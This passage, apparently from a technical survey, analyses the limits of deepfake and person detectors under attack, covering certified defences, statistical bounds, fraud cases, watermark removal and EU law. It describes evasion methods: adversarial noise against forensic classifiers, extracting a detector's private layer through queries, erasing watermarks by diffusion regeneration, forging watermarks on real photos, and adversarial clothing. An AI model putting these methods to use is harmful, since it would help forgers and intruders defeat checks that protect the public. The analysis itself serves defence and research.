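For a change of 0.2, this gives a share of 68%, so the fake stays flagged. At 0.32, the share falls to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone.

A certified 2-norm radius of 0.32 would have stopped some attacks from 2020. Carlini and Farid got 89.7% of fakes past a classifier by changing 4% of the pixels by one brightness level, a change with a 2-norm of at most 0.30. But the radius is too small to cover a one-level change to every colour value in a 224 by 224 image, which has a 2-norm of 1.52, or the common budget of 8/255 per value, which allows a 2-norm of up to 12.2.

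The software also has to estimate p from a sample, so practical certificates use a cautious lower bound on p, according to *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). If 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, and the radius at σ = 0.25 would be only 0.95. Certifying a one-level change to the whole image therefore takes more noise.

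Noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts a colour value by about 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. On photographs of everyday objects, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right 67% of the time at this noise level, and they could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of images. At σ = 1, it was right 44% of the time, and they could certify a correct answer at radius 3 for 12% of images. They note that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Larger images may help less with forensic traces, which are often as fine as the noise.

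Does any forensic signal survive? Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, give a formula for how far random noise blurs the difference between real and fake images. Applied to pixels, it means that a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1, and W is the average distance between real and fake images when each is paired with the closest suitable partner. At σ = 0.25, the limit is 48 percentage points for W = 0.32 and 99.8 for W = 1.52. A difference of one brightness level across the whole picture could thus survive the noise in principle, because weak evidence from many pixels adds up.

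A trained classifier still has to find that evidence. Saberi and colleagues trained deepfake detectors to tolerate different amounts of noise added to the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Detectors that could tolerate more noise had lower AUCs. Recent smoothing methods, such as the one in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification, but this would erase much of the forensic evidence, as purification does.

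### Guarantees against patches

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a small certified radius doesn't help against it. The first provable defence against patches that hide objects from a detector, which Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, introduced, limits how much of the picture a patch can influence. It adds a second network whose features each depend on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. These squares start about 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most

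$$\left\lceil \frac{32+33-1}{8} \right\rceil = 8$$

features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in the whole picture. The second network estimates where objects are, and the system raises an alarm if the main detector has drawn no box there.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes software that removes the patch without having to find it. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. Each line divides the picture into two parts, and the detector examines each part with the other blanked out, which makes 120 extra runs. If a line misses the patch, one of the two parts contains none of it, so the attacker cannot change what the detector finds there. The software then merges duplicate boxes in a way that cannot discard the object entirely.

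The team certifies an object if, for every position the patch could take, at least one patch-free half shows enough of the object for the detector to find it. Certified recall is the share of all objects that pass this check. The table compares both defences on the same detector, with a square patch covering 1% of the picture. VOC, like COCO, is a standard collection of everyday photographs.

| Defence and dataset | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch over object |
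|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |

In these figures, a box counts even if its label is wrong. If the label must be right, ObjectSeeker's result on VOC with the patch over the object falls from 21.5% to 18.0%. The test is also generous about location, because a box counts if it covers any part of the object.

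The last column matters most for an intruder carrying a patch. In a square picture, a square patch covering 1% of the area is a tenth as wide as the frame. If someone 1.75 m tall fills half the frame's height, the patch is 35 cm wide, close to the size of the printed patches in earlier tests. The figures are low partly because many objects in these datasets are tiny. Xiang and Mittal found that over 15% of VOC and 44% of COCO objects were smaller than their 32-pixel patch.

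Objects without a certificate may still be hard to hide, because the proof has to cover every position and every pattern, including colours that no printer can produce. A camera also captures many frames, and one certified frame is enough to raise an alarm.

Clothing breaks the assumption behind ObjectSeeker's certificate, which is that a line can separate the attacker's pattern from a recognisable part of the person. When a patterned shirt and trousers cover someone from neck to ankles, a horizontal line can isolate only the head or the feet, and a vertical line through the body crosses the pattern. The detector would have to recognise a person from the head alone, and a patterned hat or hood would hide much of that too. ObjectSeeker can therefore certify little against the combined outfit that beat nine other defences.

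Several smaller patches cause a similar problem. With two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches could lie over them. This figure comes from a test on 200 pictures and a sample of patch positions.

Newer work on certified masking has focused on image classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) describes a smaller set of masks that is guaranteed to cover a patch, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed warnings to images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. Neither method makes more of the person visible to a detector when clothing covers the body.

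### The limit set by resemblance

For forensic classifiers, there is a limit that better engineering can't overcome. Any detector divides all possible images into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set A. The true positive rate is the probability that a fake falls in A, written F(A), and the false positive rate is the probability that a real photo does, written R(A). The total variation distance T is the largest difference between these probabilities that any set can produce:

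$$T=\max_A |F(A)-R(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |F(x)-R(x)|.$$

It is 0 if fakes and real photos have exactly the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. Since T is the largest possible difference, every detector must satisfy

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR}+T.$$

The limit on AUC follows because AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The curve can rise no higher than FPR + T, and never above 1. With u for the false positive rate,

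$$\text{AUC} \le \int_0^{1-T}(u+T)\,du+\int_{1-T}^{1}1\,du=\frac12+T-\frac{T^2}{2}.$$

For T = 0.2, the AUC can't exceed 0.68. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 21% of fakes. If 1 upload in 1,000 is fake, only about 2% of that detector's flags would be correct. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives a matching result for total errors. When half the images are fake, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − T)/2, or 40% in this example.

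*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) introduced the AUC limit for machine-written text, but the derivation doesn't depend on the data being text, so the limit also holds for images and sound. An AUC above 0.9 requires T to be at least 0.55. Saberi and colleagues' limit for noise-tolerant detectors has the same form, but it replaces T with the erf formula and adds a small term for verdicts that noise changes.

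A detector may do much worse than the limit. Suppose every image is of kind A, B or C. Real photos are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, while fakes are 30% A, 30% B and 40% C, so T is again 0.2. Flagging every C catches 40% of fakes but also flags 20% of real photos. To keep false alarms at 1%, the platform could flag only one C in 20, which would catch 2% of fakes. A detector could reach the limit of 21% if, for example, some recognisable flaw appeared in 21% of fakes and only 1% of real photos.

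### How different are real and fake images?

Nobody knows T for real photographs and a modern generator, because calculating it would require the probability of every possible picture. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* also notes that the formula doesn't estimate these probabilities or guarantee that a trained detector will find the best rule. The best rule may depend on whose pictures the platform receives. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticises the earlier results on text for assuming one known distribution of human writing. Photographs from different phones, editing programs and websites vary in a similar way.

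Rearranging the inequality gives T ≥ TPR − FPR, so a working detector sets a minimum for T. LinkedIn's classifier caught 98% of faces from familiar generators with 0.5% false alarms, so T was at least 0.975 for those faces and photos. It caught 19.4% of Midjourney faces, which shows only that T was at least 0.189. The true value could have been far higher, because the classifier had never trained on that generator.

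Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove that detection becomes guesswork if a generator reproduces the distribution of real images perfectly. They also trained a diffusion model on each of 19 datasets of small images, and six detectors to recognise its output. In these experiments, however, a fully retrained ResNet was nearly perfect on most datasets. Detection was easiest for datasets of medium complexity, because the generators copied very simple images too well and their mistakes were harder to notice in very varied ones. On medical scans, all six detectors became very accurate when the images were 128 pixels wide instead of 32.

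Part of that improvement came from the generator copying larger pictures less faithfully. Better generators might not have this weakness, so the experiment can't predict T for future models. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) argues that real and generated images will always be distinguishable because their distributions differ, but reliable detection needs more than a nonzero difference. With T = 0.001, a detector with 1% false alarms could catch at most 1.1% of fakes.

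More material from the same source can make up for a small difference. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if T = δ for one sample, then for n independent samples from the same source

$$T_n \ge 1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}.$$

The detector can count how many samples fall in the set that separates the two sources best. For δ = 0.2, this guarantees a T of at least 0.73 with 100 samples and 0.96 with 200. A platform could use this method against an account that posts hundreds of generated portraits. This method doesn't help with a single news photo, and a forger can spread fakes over many accounts or mix them with real photographs.

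Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, apply the same idea to the pixels of one image. They treat n pixels as independent samples whose distributions differ by T₁, and the chance of error is then at most

$$(1-T_1^2)^{n/2}.$$

For T₁ = 0.01, this is 8% for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and about two in a million for one of 512 by 512. Real pixels are far from independent, since thousands of pixels in a patch of blue sky carry nearly the same information. The formula would also give the same result if someone shuffled the pixels. It explains well why large images can help a detector, but it is a poor basis for predicting the detector's error rate.

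Developers can increase T by adding a watermark to everything their generator produces. Saberi and colleagues attacked several subtle watermarks by adding noise to the images and removing it with a diffusion model, which lowered the detectors' AUC below 0.65. A stronger watermark, Tree-Ring, resisted this attack, but noise prepared on a surrogate model lowered its detector's AUC to 0.14 with changes of at most 2/255.

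### When the forger can edit the fakes

Under attack, a detector is limited by the distance that remains after the forger's edits. In the example with three kinds of image, suppose the forger can turn a quarter of the C images into A images. The fakes are then 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, and T falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the forger can convert half of them, T falls to 0 and the detector can do no better than chance.

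Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proved that this remaining distance is also what the best possible detector can achieve. With f(x) for the probability that it accepts image x as real,

$$\max_f\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\big(\mathbb E_R[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q} \mathrm{TV}(R,Q).$$

R is the distribution of real photos, and 𝒬 contains every distribution the forger can produce by editing fakes within the rules. The bracketed term is the acceptance rate for real photos minus the acceptance rate for attacked fakes, or TPR − FPR. TV is the total variation distance. Yao checked the identity by computer on 20 tiny artificial examples, but did not estimate the distance for realistic images.

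Existing detectors can fail well before this limit. Yao attacked a CLIP-based classifier with changes of up to 8/255, and it gave the fakes a higher average "human" score (0.41) than genuine photographs (0.33), although the best possible detector might still have separated the two.

Yao also proved that if a surrogate's score never differs from the target's by more than ε, an attack that works perfectly on the surrogate comes within 2ε of the best white-box attack. Such a surrogate is easy to obtain when a detector adds a simple private layer to a public encoder and returns full scores, because the attacker can calculate the layer's parameters by solving linear equations. Yao recovered one such layer almost exactly with 2,048 queries.

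Attacks on three CLIP-based detectors succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker saw all the scores, but between 0% and 9% of the time when the detectors returned only a verdict and could decline to answer. Hiding the scores makes a successful attack harder to find but does not change the statistical limit.

### Forger and analyst as players in a game

Game theory can be used to study the forger's and the analyst's choices together. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, Barni and Tondi (2013) consider an analyst who must decide whether a sequence, such as an image's pixels, came from a particular source, while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The forger starts with a sequence from another source and may alter it up to a distortion limit. The forger gains whatever the analyst loses, and each chooses a strategy without seeing the other's.

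Barni and Tondi restrict the analyst to the sequence's histogram, which records how often each value occurs but not where. For long sequences, they find that only one pair of strategies remains after each side repeatedly discards any option that is always worse than another. They also define an indistinguishability region, the set of sources that a forger can disguise too well for the analyst to detect reliably. This region is larger when both sides know the genuine source only from examples than when they know it exactly, which helps the forger.

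A follow-up, *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014), treats the disguise as a transport problem. Suppose pixels have only three brightness levels, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in the genuine source and 30%, 30% and 40% in the forger's. Moving 20% of the forger's pixels down two levels makes the histograms match, with an average distortion of 0.4 levels per pixel. A forger allowed that much distortion can defeat any test that uses only the histogram.

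A matching histogram doesn't mean that the pictures are indistinguishable. The noise that hid JPEG compression repaired the histogram, but analysts then detected the noise from correlations between neighbouring values. The game has a clean solution partly because the analyst isn't allowed to use such correlations.

Who moves first can decide the result. Suppose fakes carry two traces, the platform can check for only one per upload, and the forger can remove only one. If the platform announces a fixed check, the forger removes that trace and always gets through. If the forger must choose first and the platform knows the choice, the platform checks for the other trace and always catches the fake. If the platform picks a check at random for each upload, it catches half the fakes, even if the forger knows the policy.

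*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) follows the usual terminology in calling a game Stackelberg when one player sees the other's move before choosing, and Nash when both choose at once. Yao's theorem shows that the order doesn't matter when both sides can randomise freely and the platform can use any detector. Real platforms have only a few trained models, so the order usually matters.

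A platform that installs a fixed detector moves first, and forgers can adapt to it. *A Research Agenda* (2019) points out that even a detector that is 99% accurate on random samples can then fail in practice, because a forger needs only one fake to pass, and the detector's approval would make that fake more credible. A fact-checker who returns to an old photo moves second, because the forger can no longer change it. An intruder who has printed a garment to evade detection has also moved first, since the operator can replace the detector before the intruder arrives.

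### Why a visible person is different

A perfect deepfake could match a real photograph pixel for pixel, and then nothing in the file would reveal its origin. Person detectors don't have this limit, because someone in adversarial clothing still looks like a person, and a photo of them in a corridor differs from one of the empty corridor.

How well people can tell two kinds of picture apart sets a minimum for the total variation distance, T, between them. If a guard notices the wearer in 99% of pictures and wrongly reports someone in 1% of empty ones, T is at least 0.98 and the limit on AUC is almost 1. For generated images, Aczel and colleagues cite studies in which people were right only about 62% of the time. If half the pictures were fake, that proves only that T was at least 0.24.

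When a person detector misses someone a guard can plainly see in the picture, it has failed to use information that a better detector could use. But the guard's success doesn't tell engineers how to train such a detector, and certified masking still can't guarantee detection when adversarial clothing covers most of the body.

The statistical limit applies again when the person is hard for anyone to see. A distant figure may occupy only a few dark pixels, and good camouflage can match the bushes behind the person wearing it. Both patch defences exclude the extreme case. Xiang and Mittal require the object to remain recognisable to a human, and Xiang and colleagues assume that the patch doesn't cover the object completely.

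## How much do these attacks matter outside the laboratory?

A fake can get past an automated check in three ways that are easy to confuse. Deliberate evasion means altering the fake so that a forensic classifier misses it. A generalisation failure happens when the classifier misses an unaltered fake because it comes from an unfamiliar generator. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into software designed to receive live footage.

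Injection mainly threatens identity checks, such as a video selfie for opening an account. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* contrasts it with a presentation attack, in which someone holds a photo, mask or screen up to a real camera. An injector can use a virtual camera, a program that imitates a physical one. To stop this, the operator has to check where the video comes from as well as what it shows. The article quotes the marketing chief of Verifyo, who says there were roughly five times as many injection attacks as presentation attacks in 2022. That figure is second-hand, so it is at best a rough guide.

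Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google's biometric account protection* describes a test by Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. An employee tried twice to enrol a synthetic face in Google's video-selfie check, using commercial software for live face-swapping and camera manipulation, and succeeded both times. Two attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, since a method that works 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time. The account belonged to Reality Defender, so the test didn't show that an attacker could take over someone else's. The test also used no adversarial noise. But injecting video in place of the camera feed could make such noise more practical, because the attacker controls every pixel and the noise doesn't have to survive being filmed.

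### What real attackers have done

Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* recounts three fraud cases. In 2019, fraudsters cloned a chief executive's voice and used it to tell an executive at a British energy company to transfer €220,000. A follow-up call raised suspicion. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised $25.5 million in transfers during a video conference with deepfaked colleagues. The fraud was discovered weeks later, when the accounts didn't match. At Ferrari, an executive stopped an impersonator by asking a question that only the real chief executive could answer.

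Forensic software played no part in how any of these cases ended. The fraudsters could steal large sums without needing to fool a detector, and the student who invented a congressional candidate didn't need adversarial noise either. These cases don't show that evasion is useless, because the fraudsters may never have faced a detector.

Reviews of attacks on other AI systems reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. One recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a working product, and it is unclear who else would want to carry it out. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between researchers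 and industry that could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

Network intrusion is an imperfect comparison, though. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. A deepfake forger, however, can change any pixel, download open detectors and pay to query commercial ones.

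Documented malicious use of adversarial examples appears to be rare, but the record probably understates actual use. When an altered fake gets past a platform's detector, the result is the same as when the detector misses an ordinary fake. Someone would have to find the unaltered fake, or notice that another detector gives strange results on the file, to discover the attack.

### Is ordinary failure the bigger problem?

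According to Help Net Security, researchers at the Vector Institute think detectors have a structural problem even without an attacker. Detectors look for signs such as blending at the edge of a swapped face, flicker between frames or a missing pulse in the skin. Newer generators produce whole frames with no blending step and keep motion consistent, and compression on video calls and social networks removes much of the remaining evidence. The researchers propose also checking the conversation for signs of manipulation, such as a request that exceeds the speaker's authority or unusual pressure. This is still largely a research agenda, drawn mostly from work on text scams. The controls that have stopped fraud in practice are simpler, such as calling back on a known number.

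A rough calculation supports their priorities for a platform. Suppose a platform uses LinkedIn's 2023 classifier and receives 1,000 fakes, 700 from familiar generators and 300 from Midjourney. At the published catch rates of 98% and 19.4%, it would miss 14 fakes from the familiar generators and about 242 from Midjourney. If the makers of ten of the 1,000 fakes also used a perfect evasion attack, the platform would miss at most ten more.

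The opposing argument is that missed fakes should be weighed by the harm they do rather than counted. One forged recording in a criminal trial can do more harm than hundreds of invented profile photos, and its maker has a stronger reason to attack the detector. Developers can also reduce generalisation failures by training on examples from the new generator, but this doesn't prevent evasion. White-box attacks still defeated the detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues had retrained.

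A false "real" verdict can also make a fake more convincing than it would be with no detector at all. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, use the standard formula for how a test result should change the probability that an item is authentic:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{\Lambda\,P(H)}{\Lambda\,P(H)+1-P(H)}.$$

H is the hypothesis that the item is authentic, and E is the test result. Λ is the likelihood ratio, the chance of that result for an authentic item divided by its chance for a fake.

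Suppose that a detector passes 99% of real recordings and 1% of fakes. Λ, the ratio of these two rates, is then 99, and a "real" verdict raises the probability that a recording is authentic from 50% to 99%. Now suppose that one forger in ten uses an attack that works 90% of the time. The share of fakes that pass rises to 9.9%, Λ falls to 10, and the same verdict raises the probability only to 91%. If the court knew that anyone forging this recording would have used the attack, Λ would be 1.1 and the probability 52%, but a court that relied on the detector's benchmark error rates would still calculate 99% in either case.

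The two authors propose admitting digital evidence only if Λ is at least 10. In this example, a small minority of capable forgers is enough to lower an excellent detector's Λ to that limit. For a platform that screens millions of uploads, generalisation failure is probably the more urgent problem, but anyone who relies on a detector to settle a single important case has to take evasion seriously.

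### Making real footage look fake

Someone caught on video may want a detector to classify the footage as fake. Small pixel changes can cause this error, as Carlini and Farid showed with photos. The attacker doesn't need access to the original file and can alter a copy, run it through a public detector and publish the result.

Even that may be unnecessary. If 20 detectors each flag 5% of real videos, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given real video is

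$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 .$$

Real detectors share some of their errors, so the true chance would be lower, but a person who can choose which verdict to publish still has an advantage. An investigator can counter an altered copy by testing the original file, if someone kept it.

Watermarks that identify AI output create another way to discredit a real picture. *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) describes published attacks that forge these watermarks without access to the watermarking system's internals. An attacker could add a forged watermark to a genuine photograph, and a checker would report it as AI-generated.

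### Intruders and protesters

An adversarial garment is more useful to an intruder, who needs to avoid an alarm for a few minutes, than to a protester, who usually wants to avoid being identified. A patterned shirt leaves the face visible, and face recognition can search for faces directly, so it may work even when a person detector misses the body. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a stadium that compares faces in its recordings with a database after an incident. Camera operators can also run a better detector on stored footage long after a protest.

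Another of the Commission's examples is police software that follows a fleeing suspect between cameras by clothing colour and body outline. A garment with a rare, bold pattern might make this tracking easier, and would certainly help a human observer. The clothing could still offer some privacy where a system analyses or stores images only of the people its detector finds, but the wearer would rarely know which cameras work that way.

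Clothing that hides people from every detector also creates a safety risk, because someone who wears it for privacy may go undetected by driving systems, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

A seller's claim that a garment "defeats AI surveillance" would mean little unless the seller named the detector, the distance, the camera angle and the share of frames in which the garment worked. Buyers have good reason to be cautious, since some published research designs had little effect on newer detectors or at a distance in independent tests.

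A pattern sold openly is also easier to defend against, because developers of detectors can buy it and train on it. They may not need to, since adversarial training on faint noise alone was enough to defeat one ready-made outfit in filmed tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Signed records and watermarks

A signed provenance record lets people check a picture's origin and edits without judging its appearance. The camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It puts the hash in a record of the file's origin and edits, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

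This check has no score that an attacker can lower by following a gradient. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva explain that forging a record is computationally infeasible as long as the signing method and keys are secure. Their threat model does, however, allow for an attacker who steals a key on a budget below $50,000. A forger could also display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The record would then identify the camera correctly but contain no sign that the scene was staged.

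More often, the picture loses its record when someone takes a screenshot or a social network re-encodes the file. Genuine photos lose their records this way too, so a missing record proves little, although a valid one is good evidence of where a file came from.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Vanishing Watermarks*, tested whether three such watermarks, StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE, also survive diffusion regeneration. They hid messages in 500 photographs, then used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old public model, to add about 30% noise and remove it. The pictures looked much the same afterwards, but almost none of the messages were recoverable. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the watermark, and an ordinary user might erase one by accident with an AI photo filter.

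Guo and colleagues also prove that enough diffusion destroys all information about the hidden message, though enough diffusion would destroy the picture as well. The attack matters in practice because the watermark disappears first, and the evidence for that comes from the experiment rather than the proof. In an earlier paper, *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025), strong noise or JPEG compression left 30% to 50% of StegaStamp and TrustMark watermarks detectable, while regeneration left fewer than 5%.

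Watermarks built into the generator are also vulnerable. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that pushed detection below 50% for three leading designs, including Tree-Ring. Someone who has the generator's parameters can remove one of these watermarks, Stable Signature, by retraining the generator, and so may not need to attack the picture.

Less is known about SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, which Guo and colleagues did not test. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites a finding that basic edits weaken SynthID's signal, but gives no figures. New designs may hold up better. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes a watermark with a security proof, though the proof covers only the kind of attacker it assumes.

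*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) compares a disputed picture with one regenerated from the author's original settings, rather than hiding a signal in the picture. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, regeneration attacks never stopped the method from linking a picture to its author's settings. This helps an artist who wants to claim a picture, but not someone trying to expose a forger, who has no reason to hand over the settings.

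A watermark is therefore most useful when the checker finds it. If the checker finds none, the picture may be real, may come from a generator that adds no watermark, or may have gone through a regeneration attack. A forensic classifier could still help in the last case, because regeneration leaves its own traces.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest a test in which a checker must still find at least 70% of marks after six standard kinds of processing, at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, but this isn't a legal standard.

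Article 15 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is the relevant rule for detectors. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum detection rate. It also requires resilience to errors and faults that involve no attacker, which could cover some of a detector's failures on fakes from new generators.

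These duties are not yet in force. The amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but a system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

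Many forensic classifiers fall outside Article 15. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page counts tools that help police check evidence for deepfakes as high-risk. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this category also covers criminal courts, but not private firms that act on their own behalf, even to meet a legal obligation. The robustness requirement would therefore apply to a classifier used by police, but not to the same classifier used by a social network to screen uploads.

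Person detectors also usually fall outside the high-risk biometrics category. The Commission's *Biometrics* page excludes cameras that only detect human presence, and gives the example of thermal cameras used to detect trespassers on railway tracks. Such a system could still be high-risk for another reason, such as being a safety component. For safety components in machinery, which could include the person detector in an industrial robot, the amending regulation obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028.
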